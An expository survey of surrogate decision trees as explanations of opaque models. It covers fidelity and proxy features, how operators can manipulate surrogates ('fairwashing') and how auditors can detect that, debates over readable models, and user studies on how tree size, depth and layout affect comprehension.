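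A fidelity score does not show whether a surrogate's explanation is stable. Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people using local linear surrogates, and varied how he generated the nearby cases used to fit them. The surrogates' coefficients changed more than their agreement with the forest on new cases did.

### Features that stand in for other features

Suppose the bank's opaque model uses only postcode, lending to everyone in the north of the city and to nobody in the south. Of 800 applicants, 400 live in each half. In the north 380 earn more than 30,000, and in the south only 20 do. The bank leaves postcode out of the surrogate's features, and CART produces a tree with one split, on income at 30,000. The tree agrees with the model on 760 applicants, a fidelity of 95%, but a reader would probably conclude from it that the bank lends on the basis of income.

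If the bank had included postcode, CART would have split on it, since that lowers the Gini impurity by 0.5, while splitting on income lowers it by only 0.405. But if the two features matched perfectly, the splits would tie and CART could choose either. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) uses such a case to prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can rest entirely on the wrong feature. Adding more applicants of the same kind would not break the tie, because the two features would still match.

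To separate them, the bank can change one feature at a time. It can move each of the same 800 applicants to the other half of the city in the data, keep their incomes the same and run the model again. All 800 decisions flip while the tree's predictions stay the same, so agreement falls from 95% to 5%. Many of these invented applicants are unusual, but the bank needs such cases for this test.

Rudin describes the opposite error in the debate over COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear approximation of COMPAS that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in all the data she has worked with, so a model that uses only those two could have the same approximation. She thinks COMPAS may well not depend on race except through such correlations. She would call these approximations "summaries of predictions"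 or "trends" rather than "explanations".

### Trees arranged by the operator

The faults so far can arise by accident, but Wilhelm and Zweig asked whether a dishonest bank could cause them deliberately. Their bank approves a creature only if all its features have favourable values, and being an elf is one of the requirements, so no ogre gets a loan. They proved that if the features are independent, CART splits on them in order of how common the favourable value is, starting with the rarest. A bank that chooses its own sample can therefore push species to the bottom of the tree by including many elves.

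Suppose half the creatures in the sample have a high salary, 60% have a steady job, 70% have no arrears and 80% are elves. CART splits on salary, then job, then arrears, and splits on species only at the fourth level. If the regulator has limited the tree to depth 3, species never appears in it.

| | Elves | Ogres | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the model | 21% | 0% | 16.8% |
| Approved by the depth-3 tree | 21% | 21% | 21% |
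| Fidelity | 100% | 79% | 95.8% |

The tree has high overall fidelity but wrongly suggests that the bank ignores species. Measuring fidelity leaf by leaf hints at the problem, since the only leaf that predicts approval agrees with the model on 80% of its cases, while every other leaf agrees on all of them. Wilhelm and Zweig point out that anyone who can run the model on a random sample and compare approval rates by species will immediately find that it rejects every ogre.

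If the regulator supplies the sample, the bank can adjust only its model. When a share *x* of the sample is ogres and the model uses *k* features, the bank can approve up to (1 − *x*)^*k* of all applicants and still keep species at the lowest level of the tree. With four features and 20% ogres, this limit is 41%. With equal numbers of elves and ogres it is about 6%, so the bank would have to reject at least 94% or so of applicants to maintain the disguise.

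Their last case is more realistic. Every creature with a high salary gets a loan, none with a low salary does, and among those with a medium salary only elves do. The two species are equally common. Up to half of all creatures can have a medium salary before the tree splits on species first, so the top split can fail to show that half the ogres are refused loans that elves with the same salary get.

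This result concerns only the first level of the tree. If half the creatures have a medium salary, a quarter a high one and a quarter a low one, CART can first split off the low earners and then split the rest by species. A depth-2 tree would even exaggerate the discrimination, because it would also predict refusal for the high-earning ogres.

If a model refuses anyone who fails any one of several requirements, all the requirements matter equally, but a tree has to put one of them first and one last. Someone who sees only the top levels of the tree therefore can't infer that a missing feature has little influence. They need to know who chose the sample and how often the model approves each group.

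Other researchers have searched directly for flattering surrogates. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program that produces rule lists, which are trees with a single long branch. It scores each list by

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

where unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, and β and λ set how much unfairness and length count. The program generates many lists, and the operator picks a convenient one. For a random forest that predicted high incomes, with a gap of 0.13 between men and women, they found a list with 90.8% fidelity and a gap of 0.058. For re-arrest, the gap between racial groups fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but the list agreed with the forest on only 74.8% of cases, which ought to make a reader suspicious.

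*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) extended the attack to decision trees and logistic regressions. It reports detailed figures for the logistic regressions, where surrogates with less than half the model's unfairness kept a fidelity above 92% on income data, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on credit card defaults. Fidelity was similar for people whose data the operator had not used to build the surrogates. Many surrogates also fitted other models. One that matched a neural network on 95% of cases matched three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%. An auditor who waits for fidelity to drop on new people, or after the operator updates the model, will miss most of these surrogates.

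They suggest finding the range of unfairness among all surrogates that reach a given fidelity. If the range is wide, as it was for the income data, one surrogate that looks fair is poor evidence that the model is fair. A more direct test, based on Balagopalan and colleagues' result, is to compare the surrogate's signed errors between groups. If the surrogate shows a gap of 0.058 and the model's gap is 0.13, those errors must differ by 0.072. But anyone who can calculate them has the model's decisions and can measure its unfairness without a surrogate. A misleading tree can still deceive people who see it but not the decisions, such as a rejected applicant.

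Lakkaraju and Bastani surveyed 47 law students, who objected most to the use of race and gender in bail decisions and most wanted a model to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the other two factors, and approximated it with sets of if-then rules. They showed each of 41 students from the survey either the model itself or one approximation, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

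| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are very large, and fidelity can't account for them. The students relied on the features they saw, although the researchers had warned them that the rules were only correlational. When six other students could explore the model with a tool that answered questions such as how it treats defendants of different races, only one trusted the model.

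### The diabetes tree

Bastani and colleagues' diabetes tree shows how researchers can use a surrogate as a source of questions. The tree approximates a random forest that used diagnoses, prescriptions and demographic facts. One branch covered patients over 50 with high cholesterol. Within that branch, the tree classified patients with any of several diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection, as low risk and the others as high risk.

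A physician told the researchers that these diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes. The physician suggested that patients with these diagnoses had seen a doctor in the past year, who might have recommended ways to reduce their risk. The researchers then checked the records and found that, among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no earlier visit had a significantly higher risk of diabetes, even though one would expect people who go to the doctor to be sicker. This supports the physician's explanation but doesn't prove it.

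The danger was that a clinic following the forest might withdraw medical attention from patients marked as low risk, when that attention may have been why they were doing well. Ranking the features by overall influence on the forest would not have exposed this. None of the diagnoses in that branch was among the top 40, because the effect exists only in this subgroup. For instance, abdominal pain had a correlation of 0.008 with high risk among all patients and −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol.

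The researchers also checked the tree's answers against the forest. They used questions about the tree that they had written for a user study, such as whether quitting smoking would lower the predicted risk of a certain group. To get the forest's answer, they used generated patients who met the question's conditions and, if the question was about changing a feature, changed that feature. Of the four questions they could check, the tree got all four right and a rule list extracted from the same forest got three right. Four questions are very few, but changing one feature at a time is the same test that would have exposed the postcode model.

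The forest predicted poorly, with an F1 of 0.24 on test patients. A rule that labelled everybody high risk would have scored 0.21 if the test patients had the same diabetes rate as all patients, 11.8%. The tree therefore describes what a weak model learned, and its leaves are not a sound basis for medical advice. The finding about doctor's visits is better supported because the researchers confirmed the pattern in the patients' records and saw a similar one in a tree for a second healthcare provider.

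### Rudin's objection and the replies

Rudin thinks these checks are the wrong remedy for high-stakes decisions, and that people should use a readable model to make the decision in the first place. She argues that adding a surrogate to an opaque model leaves its owner with two models to troubleshoot. She also argues that if a surrogate agrees with its model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a person who can't tell which tenth has no grounds for trusting either model. Leaf scores partly answer this second objection by showing where the errors are, but they don't catch a surrogate that uses different features from the model.

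She also worries that people will make mistakes when they use complicated models. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error.

Her case depends heavily on whether a readable model can be as accurate as an opaque one. Rizzo, Marcuzzo and colleagues (2023) offer an example in her favour in *Stop overkilling simple tasks with black-box models and use transparent models instead*. They graded the ripeness of crates of bananas from 927 photographs. A CART tree that used only the average red, green and blue values was right 97.2% of the time, while three neural networks scored 93.5%, 97.4% and 99.7%. The tree beat one network and nearly equalled another, but the best network made about a ninth as many mistakes as the tree. Whether that difference matters depends on how much harm a mistake does, which is little for bananas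 but could be a lot for a diagnosis.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) answers Rudin by comparing imperfect explanations of opaque models with the explanations of human experts, who are also prone to confirmation bias and overconfidence. It argues that we don't replace expert judgement with fixed if-then rules because of these flaws, so we should refine the explanations of models and validate them systematically. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects surrogates outright. It is weaker against Rudin, who objects to using a surrogate where an equally accurate readable model is available. The comparison with experts doesn't show that no such model is available.

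*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports a harsher criticism, that any match between such an explanation and the model's reasoning is a matter of chance. This goes too far for surrogate trees, because they are fitted to resemble the model's outputs, and tests like the postcode one can show whether the tree and the model also use the same features.

Rudin proposes two rules that would force the comparison. The first would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performed as well. The second, weaker rule would require an organisation that introduced an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. Outsiders would still need surrogates under either rule. Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) note that building a transparent model requires the cooperation of whoever runs the system, but someone with access only to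 its outputs can fit a surrogate. A regulator or journalist who does this also chooses the sample, the features and the depth, which removes most of the opportunities for manipulation that Wilhelm and Zweig describe.

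## How the size and shape of a tree affect its readers

A surrogate tree fails if its readers can't follow it, even if it passes every check, and so does a tree that makes the decisions itself. Researchers usually judge readability by counting leaves or levels, assuming that smaller trees are easier to read. A few have tested this on people. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports probably the most detailed of these tests, an online survey of 98 questions about small trees.

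### A survey about animals

Piltaver and colleagues' 69 participants were AI researchers at an institute in Slovenia, and staff and students from an informatics department in Croatia. All 69 did the first task and 52 finished the survey. The trees sorted 101 animals into seven classes, such as mammal, fish and insect, by features such as whether the animal has a backbone. The team chose animals because everyone knows enough about them. The 11 basic trees had 3 to 11 leaves and depths of 2 to 7. Some had splits with three or four branches, which CART never produces.

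Four of the six tasks had right answers:

| Task | What participants had to do | Questions | Average time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class of a described animal | 30 | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Explain | Say which features would have to change, stay the same or be irrelevant for an animal to land in another given class | 18 | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about animals | 23 | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
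| Discover | Find the unusual property of some members of a class, such as birds that don't fly | 8 | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

In the *rate* task, participants rated how comprehensible each of the 11 trees was on a five-level scale. In the *compare* task, they saw eight pairs of trees side by side and said which tree in each pair was easier to comprehend, and by how much.

The survey's main new measure was *question depth*, the depth of the deepest leaf a reader must reach to answer a given question. For example, if a bank's five-level tree refuses anyone with an unpaid court judgment at the first split, classifying such an applicant has a question depth of 1. Classifying one who reaches the last split has a question depth of 5.

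Piltaver and colleagues isolated the effect of question depth by comparing each person's answers to questions that differed by one step in depth, with the number of leaves and branches per split held constant. In the classify task, the deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and people rated it significantly harder in 16. More leaves also slowed people down, but only when the question was not trivial. The effect of leaves was closer to that of question depth in the validate and discover tasks, where readers have to look through more than a single path in the tree.

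Participants made more errors on deeper questions in every task except classify, where nearly everyone was right, but the increase was never statistically significant. In the explain task, participants had to click once for every level of question depth, so some of the extra time they took on deeper questions must have been spent clicking.

### Leaves against depth

When people rated a whole tree, the number of leaves mattered most. It had a correlation of 0.97 with the average difficulty rating, compared with 0.88 for the total number of nodes, 0.57 for depth and 0.17 for the number of branches per split. In comparisons of two trees, more than 90% of participants found a tree with 4 leaves more comprehensible than one with 10. When both trees had 9 leaves and three-way splits, but one had depth 2 and the other depth 4, 35% saw no difference, and those with a clear preference divided about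 evenly. Piltaver and colleagues concluded that depth by itself has little influence.

If the 11 trees are treated as a random sample, they are few enough that the true correlation between the ratings and depth could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to almost 0.9, though the correlation with the number of leaves is almost certainly high. The 0.97 correlation with leaves is for ratings averaged over 52 people, so leaf count would predict any one person's rating less well. The direct test of depth compared only one pair of trees, which had three-way splits. CART trees use yes-or-no questions, so nine leaves need at least four levels, and the effects of depth and leaf count are harder to separate. None of the 11 trees got an average rating as bad as "difficult to comprehend", and the researchers warn against applying their results to much larger trees.

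They also proposed two scores. The first adds up the depths of all the leaves, and its correlation with the ratings was 0.74. The second adds up the number of branches at every split on the way to each leaf, then sums over the leaves. Its correlation was 0.90, or 0.94 when each leaf was weighted by the share of cases that reach it. CART trees have only two-way splits, so their unweighted second score is exactly twice the first, and both scores rank them in the same order. The gap between 0.74 and 0.90 comes from the trees with wider splits.

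The weighting is useful for CART trees too, because it favours trees in which common cases reach a leaf quickly. Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most important information and the most common cases near the top.

### Names, layout and experience

The compare task also covered how a tree is drawn. Participants answered on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 means one version is much more comprehensible than the other.

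| Preferred version | Average preference |
|---|---|
| A drawing instead of indented text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves instead of 10 | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names for features and classes instead of meaningless ones | 1.54 |
| A colour-coded drawing instead of a plainer one | 1.1 |
| Shallow branches on the left instead of branches in random order | 0.56 |

Each figure comes from one question, so the order is more reliable than the exact values. The preference for colour may be inflated, since participants had seen that style throughout the survey. They still cared more about having a drawing than about cutting the tree from 10 leaves to 4, and nearly as much about meaningful names as about the cut. A researcher who compares two trees with different labels or layouts may therefore be measuring the effect of the labels or layouts.

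Piltaver and colleagues also found that people took longer to check negated statements about a tree than positive ones, and made more mistakes. This effect was larger than that of adding leaves, branches or question depth. The study did not test routes with many "no" answers, but a rule such as "no court judgment, no guarantor, not out of work" may well cause similar trouble, which researchers can often avoid by rewording the splits.

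Experience with trees mattered most in the harder tasks. Data-mining experts classified 99% of animals correctly, and students were about three times as likely to get one wrong. Experts were right 96% of the time in the explain task and 89% in the discover task, compared with 83% and 64% for students. The two groups performed equally well only in the validate task. So no single tree size suits everyone, and Piltaver and colleagues note that surveying only students could bias the results.

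### Trees, tables and rules

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared trees with other ways of writing down a set of rules. Business students with no experience of any of the formats classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded accuracy, time and confidence. Decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case came out best.

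That result may depend on the readers and the task. Business students are familiar with tables, and the students in the study had no practice with trees. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier study in which people preferred trees to tables for games.

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked students to compare pairs of models from three tree programs and three rule-learning programs. Piltaver and colleagues report that the students found trees more understandable than rules, and more complex models less understandable. But Lage and colleagues cite the same study as finding that larger models can sometimes be easier to interpret. This may be because a very small tree can leave out features that readers expect to see. The students gave only their opinions, and nobody timed them or checked whether they could use the models.

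Lage and colleagues asked which kind of complexity slows people down. They wrote rule sets by hand, in which each line says that certain conditions lead to certain outputs. The rules described the food preferences of invented aliens or the medicines that would suit them, so that nobody could rely on outside knowledge. Participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked a recommendation, or said whether changing one input would change the result. The researchers varied three things:

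- the size of the rule set, by adding lines or lengthening them;
- the number of newly defined concepts, such as a name for a combination of symptoms that later lines use again;
- how often the same input conditions recurred in different lines.

New concepts affected people's performance more than repeated conditions did, across the tasks and in both the food and medicine versions.

These were rule sets, so the result applies to trees only by analogy, but it is relevant to every method that makes a tree smaller by making its splits more complex. Trepan's "at least two of these three" and a broad category that replaces hundreds of web pages are both new concepts that a reader has to learn. Either can remove several levels from a tree, but learning the definition uses up some of the effort saved. Reusing a feature the reader has already met probably takes less effort.

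Recent work on growing trees mostly still measures readability by leaf count and depth. *Literati* (2026) replaces the single threshold at each split with a more flexible function of the feature. On one data set, its trees needed 25 leaves to reach the training accuracy that threshold trees reached with 35, and on another they needed 20 instead of 40. A study with readers would be needed to find out whether people find the 20-leaf tree, with its more complex splits, easier to read than the 40-leaf tree.

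*Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) limits the number of steps a case goes through and allows more than two branches per split. Piltaver and colleagues showed participants a nine-leaf tree with three-way splits beside a deeper version with two-way splits. Of the participants, 42% found little or no difference between them. Half of the rest strongly preferred the deeper tree, and half strongly preferred the shallower one.

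### Routes that are longer than the reason

The applicant who earns 42,000 and owes 55,000 gets the rule "income above 30,000 and debt above 40,000 means default". The income condition is unnecessary, because the tree predicts default for any debt above 40,000, whatever she earns. If she earned 30,000 or less, a debt above 5,000 would be enough. Someone who reads the full rule might think that her income counted against her.

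The simplest case is a rule of the form "*x*₁ or *x*₂". Suppose a bank lends to anyone who has savings or a job. A tree that splits on savings first sends an applicant with a job and no savings along the path "savings no, job yes", although the job alone is enough to get the loan. Splitting on the job first puts the same kind of unnecessary condition in the path of applicants who have savings and no job.

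Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) generalised this example in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*. If any one of *m* favourable facts is enough for a loan, an exact tree must test all *m* facts on one of its routes, whatever their order, because each "no" leaves the same rule for the remaining facts. An applicant whose only favourable fact is the last one tested on that route is accepted after *m* conditions, although that one fact is enough to explain the decision. Even the smallest exact tree has this redundancy, so a better search can't remove it.

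They define a reason as a set of features from the route whose conditions guarantee the prediction, with no feature to spare. One way to find it is as follows:

1. List the leaves that give a different prediction.
2. For each of those leaves, note the features on which its conditions conflict with the route.
3. Pick features until every list contains at least one of them, then drop any that are not needed.

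Two leaves of the bank's tree predict repayment. The leaf for low incomes and debts up to 5,000 conflicts with the applicant's route on income and debt, while the leaf for higher incomes and debts up to 40,000 conflicts only on debt. Her debt rules out both leaves, so her debt alone explains the prediction. Because the second leaf conflicts only on debt, debt is also all she would have to change to get a prediction of repayment.

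A program can do this almost instantly, although finding the shortest possible reason is NP-hard. Two of the four routes in the bank's tree have an unnecessary condition. The second of these is the route for low earners with debts up to 5,000.

Izza and colleagues also found redundant features in trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers. In the trees they report for 30 data sets, none deeper than six levels, between 0% and 86% of routes had at least one redundant feature, with a median of about a third. On those routes, 17% to 45% of the features were redundant on average, depending on the data set. Published optimal trees, which researchers had designed to be small, did no better. Between 55% and 75% of their routes had redundant features, and on one route, two of the five features were enough to determine the prediction.

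A tree avoids this problem only if every condition on every path is needed for the prediction. The currency tree does, because each of its four predictions depends on both currencies. Izza and colleagues argue that such trees are rare in practice, and that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations.

Redundant questions do no harm to someone who traces a case by hand, because she has to answer every question on the route anyway and the tree still gives the right prediction. They do harm when somebody prints the route as a reason, as a bank might in a letter of refusal, or when a reader has to work out what mattered. The explain task in Piltaver and colleagues' study was close to the second case. Participants had to pick out irrelevant features, and students found this much harder than classifying.

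Even an exact reason can be too long for a person to take in. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) therefore compute shorter reasons that guarantee the prediction only with a chosen probability, in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*. Under the three-of-five rule, an exact reason for granting a loan needs three favourable facts. If the five facts are independent and each is present in half of all applicants, two are enough in 87.5% of cases, which is the chance that at least one of the other three is also favourable.

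*Succinct Explanations With Cascading Decision Trees* (2020) shortens explanations by running several small trees in sequence. As soon as one tree gives a positive prediction, the program stops and reports only the path through that tree. This cut the depth of explanations for positive cases by more than 40.8%. Cases that every tree rejects don't get shorter explanations, which is a drawback for lenders because refused applicants are usually the ones who want a reason.

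### Fewer features on a route

A route can also have many conditions but few features. "Debt between 5,000 and 40,000" takes two conditions, but the reader has only one fact to think about. Souza, Cicalese and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, call the number of different features on a route its *explanation size*. In their example, two trees of the same size and similar accuracy each have one large leaf with about 11,500 training cases. The rule for that leaf uses three features in CART's tree, but only one in theirs, with a lower and an upper limit.

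Their program usually considers only splits that leave neither side with too many pairs of cases from different classes. Among these, it chooses the split with the lowest weighted Gini impurity, after multiplying the score by 0.97 if the feature has already been used on the path to that node. This favors a feature already on the path over a new one when their scores are nearly tied.

Souza and colleagues compared their method with CART on 20 data sets, with a depth limit of 6 for both. Average accuracy was 82.3% for their trees and 82.2% for CART's, but their explanations averaged 2.93 features, compared with 3.97 for CART's. On credit card default data, explanation size fell from 4.29 to 1.45 with no loss of accuracy. On handwritten-letter data it fell from 5.50 to 3.34, but accuracy dropped from 47.9% to 44.9%. They set their method's parameter to 0.97 after seeing how it affected test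 accuracy on the same data sets. This slightly favours their method, but not by enough to explain the reduction in explanation size.

They also proved a limit on how far depth and explanation size can conflict. Among the trees that classify all *n* training cases correctly, there is always one with the smallest possible explanation size and a depth of at most log₂ *n* plus twice the smallest possible depth. With 800 loans and a smallest depth of 3, this allows up to 15 levels. No general guarantee can be much better, because on some data every tree falls short on one measure or the other. *Decision trees with short explainable rules* (Cicalese and Laber, 2025) shows that a program can come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible value on both measures in reasonable time.

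Explanation size still counts redundant features, so it can be larger than the number of features in the reason. The refused applicant's route, for example, has an explanation size of 2 but a reason of one feature. Lage and colleagues found that repeated conditions burden people relatively little, which gives explanation size some indirect support. But the conditions in their study were repeated across different lines of a rule set, not along a single route.

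### Capping depth and capping leaves

*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) distinguishes the complexity of the whole tree, which has one rule per leaf, from the complexity of the rule for a single case, which the tree's depth limits. Two exact trees for the banks with five conditions show how much the two can differ.

| | Five conditions in order | Three of five |
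|---|---|---|
| Depth | 5 | 5 |
| Leaves | 6 | 20 |
| Questions for the average applicant | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Sum of leaf depths | 20 | 90 |

A depth limit of 5 does not distinguish between these two trees. Based on Piltaver and colleagues' results, someone who has to understand the whole tree would find the second one much harder, and someone classifying applicants would usually have to follow a longer path through it. A leaf limit of 10 would allow the first tree but not the second.

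A leaf limit, unlike a depth limit, does not keep every path short. A tree with eight leaves can have a depth of 3, or it can be a chain of seven questions. The chain's length may not matter if common cases leave it early, but otherwise most readers have to follow a long path.

A depth limit is also a crude way to limit the length of rules. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) gives four as the depth a tree needs to express two rules of three conditions each. That is right if the rules share two of their conditions. If they share none, the tree needs six levels, because an applicant can meet two conditions of the first rule, fail the third, and then have to be checked against all three conditions of the second. The tree also needs 13 leaves, although the two rules can be written on two lines.

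A depth limit is the natural choice if readers will only trace single cases, but the evidence better supports a leaf limit if they have to understand, compare or remember the whole tree. Combining the two limits is often sensible at the customary depths of 3 to 5. A tree of depth 3 stays within the range of leaves that Piltaver and colleagues tested, while a full tree of depth 4 or 5 exceeds it.

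Researchers can also predict comprehension directly instead of setting fixed limits on the tree. Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, used trees to teach people to spot patients who needed further tests for cancer. Too few rules would leave out useful knowledge, and too many would overload the learners. Comprehension correlated with characteristics of the tree, so the researchers trained a model to predict it and used the predictions to choose which tree to teach. In new experiments with data on Crohn's disease, this method significantly improved both understanding and classification.

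## Experiments that use a surrogate tree to explain an opaque model

Piltaver and colleagues asked people about the tree in front of them. Explaining an opaque model with a surrogate tree is harder, because readers want to learn about a model they can't see. Researchers can test whether people follow the tree, can predict the opaque model, trust it, and make better decisions. People can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. For example, someone may follow every branch correctly and still mispredict the model wherever it disagrees with the tree.

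### Trees of depth 1, 2 and 3

In *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022) varied the depth of the tree and kept the task the same. They told 57 psychology undergraduates at Cardiff University that an AI had learned to predict which region a wine came from and was now nearly perfect. The students had to try to do the task as well as the AI.

The wines came from a public data set of 178 samples in three categories, each with 13 measurements. After a pilot study, the researchers made the task easier by dropping one category and keeping only the seven most informative measurements, such as alcohol, colour intensity and the amino acid proline. This left 130 wines, 59 in one category and 71 in the other. Every measurement was on a scale from 0 to 100.

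Each student saw a tree of depth 1, 2 or 3, or no tree at all, and stayed in the same group throughout. There were up to three phases of 60 wines each:

1. In the training phase, the tree was on the screen, and students learned after each answer whether they were right.
2. In the first test, the tree stayed but the feedback stopped.
3. In the second test, the students had neither the tree nor feedback.

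The group without a tree did only the first two phases. Students rated the AI on nine-point scales after training and after the first test, and those with a tree also rated it before training.

The three tree groups were about equally accurate, and all did much better than the group without a tree. Accuracy rose from training to the first test and fell when students no longer had the tree. Students with the depth-3 tree took roughly three times as long per wine as those with the depth-1 tree, which fits Piltaver and colleagues' findings on question depth.

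Students with deeper trees also said they trusted the AI more and understood it better. Their trust in the tree itself was about the same at depths 1 and 2 and much higher at depth 3. Students without a tree generally trusted the AI more than those with a tree of depth 1 or 2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deeper trees make an AI easier to interpret and more trusted, that an overly simple explanation can reduce trust, and that people still benefit from a tree after losing access to it.

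### How far the wine results support these conclusions

Zhang and colleagues attribute the similar accuracy at all depths to a ceiling effect. The students cared more about accuracy than speed, so extra depth slowed them down instead of causing mistakes. A ceiling is likely because, in the public data set, a single split on proline, at 755 on its original scale, puts 124 of these 130 wines in the right category. A depth-1 tree can therefore be right about 95% of the time, so deeper trees can add at most about five percentage points. Zhang and colleagues report that the same problem affected a US defence research programme on explainable AI with about 12,700 participants, where many tasks were too easy for explanations to improve performance.

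They also treat depth as a measure of fidelity, but they give no fidelity figure for any of the trees and describe no trained opaque model, so readers can't tell how much fidelity changed between depths. A deeper tree also has more splits, takes longer to use and looks more sophisticated, and any of these could raise trust. To separate depth from fidelity, a researcher could compare two trees of the same depth that match the model to different degrees. A researcher could also extend a depth-1 tree with splits whose two sides give the same prediction, which adds questions without changing fidelity.

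The researchers suspect that the benefits of depth would eventually reverse, because long trees tire people and each extra question is another chance to make a mistake. For a model with two classes, a short formula shows when this would happen. Suppose the tree agrees with the model on a share *f* of cases, the reader applies the tree correctly in a share *r*, and the two kinds of error are independent. The reader then predicts the model correctly in a share

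*f* × *r* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *r*)

of cases. The second term covers the cases in which a reading error happens to cancel an error in the tree. With a shallow tree that has 90% fidelity and readers who apply it correctly 95% of the time, people predict the model correctly in 86% of cases. With a deeper tree that has 96% fidelity but is harder to use, so that readers apply it correctly 88% of the time, the result is 85%. The extra fidelity has gained nothing. The students' answers contain the information needed to estimate *r*, since each answer either matches the tree's prediction or doesn't, but the paper reports only how often they were right.

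The trust ratings are hard to interpret because the researchers told all four groups that the AI was nearly perfect, so differences in trust can't reflect differences in the AI. Students with shallow trees may have trusted it less because a tree with one question looked too crude to describe a nearly perfect AI. This seems more likely than that they lost trust when the feedback exposed the tree's mistakes, because the researchers found no systematic change between the first trust rating, which came before any feedback, and the second. The difference in trust is also uncertain because the paper reports no significance test for it and the group without a tree had only about 13 students.

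If that explanation is right, the students were judging the AI by its surrogate. Consistent with this, the correlation between trust in the AI and trust in the tree rose from 0.46 before training to 0.60 after it and 0.74 after the first test. This would be a problem in practice, because the quality of a surrogate can differ from the quality of the model it describes.

The ratings of understanding have a similar weakness. The researchers averaged seven ratings, which apparently included how detailed and how complete the tree's explanation was. A depth-3 tree is more detailed than a depth-1 tree, so part of the increase in ratings follows from the design. The students' accuracy, which comes closer to a test of understanding, hardly differed between depths.

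The claim that the trees helped after the researchers removed them also lacks a fair comparison, because the group without a tree skipped the last phase. Students who had used a depth-1 tree for 120 wines could do well in that phase by remembering only the tree's one measurement and one number, whether or not they had learned anything about the AI.

### Trees and rule lists that describe a random forest

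Bastani and colleagues explained a real opaque model, the random forest that predicted diabetes risk. They wanted to help data scientists, so they recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. Each student got five questions about the 31-node tree and five about the rule list extracted from the same forest, and skipped any they couldn't answer in a minute or two. In one question, students had to say whether the tree classed patients over 50 who were otherwise healthy and took no medication as high risk. In another, they had to choose which group of patients a programme to help smokers quit should target.

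The students were significantly more accurate with the tree (p = 0.02), although it was much larger than the rule list. One question required them to identify which parts of the explanation mattered for patients on arthritis medication, and 91% were right with the tree, compared with 65% with the rule list. Each rule in the list applies only to people who matched none of the earlier ones, so the reader has to work out which rules a given patient can reach, whereas a tree shows this as a branch. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers adapted the questions and possible answers to each format, so some of the gap may come from the particular rules involved.

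The students also compared a 15-node tree with a set of independent if-then rules, both for a controller that balances a pole on a cart. Accuracy did not differ significantly. One question, of a kind a developer might ask, was whether the tree's action depended on the cart's position. It did, although in theory the controller's action should not. Bastani and colleagues think the simulation always started the cart in a similar place, so its position and speed were closely correlated and the controller learned to use one in place of the other. The controller might therefore fail if the cart started somewhere else.

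All eight questions were about the tree or the rules, and an answer was correct if it matched them. For the cart, the answers based on the tree were also correct for the controller, but the students never had to predict what the forest or the controller would do with a new case.

### Splits on familiar concepts

A tree can also be hard to read because its splits use unfamiliar concepts. *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2021) presents Trepan Reloaded, a version of the Trepan algorithm that prefers features corresponding to general concepts. It uses an *ontology*, a formal map of the concepts in a field. A loan ontology might record that an applicant is a kind of person and that male and female are kinds of gender. A concept is more general if it has more concepts beneath it.

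The program multiplies the information gain of a possible split by

log(number of concepts under the feature's concept) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

In an example ontology with 13 concepts, "loan applicant" has a count of 2, for itself and an empty concept that the logic requires. A split on "loan applicant" therefore keeps log 2 / log 13, or 27%, of the split's information gain. The most general concept has a count of 12, so a split on it keeps nearly all of the gain. A feature missing from the ontology scores 0, so the program can't use it.

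To test the method, the researchers trained one neural network on loan decisions and another on heart disease. They extracted six trees from each network, in three sizes of up to 30 splits, with and without the ontology. The 63 volunteers were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers; 28 held a PhD, and 47 already knew something about decision trees. Each volunteer worked with the trees for either loans or heart disease.

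| Task | Correct with Trepan | Correct with Trepan Reloaded | Time with Trepan | Time with Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a described person | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
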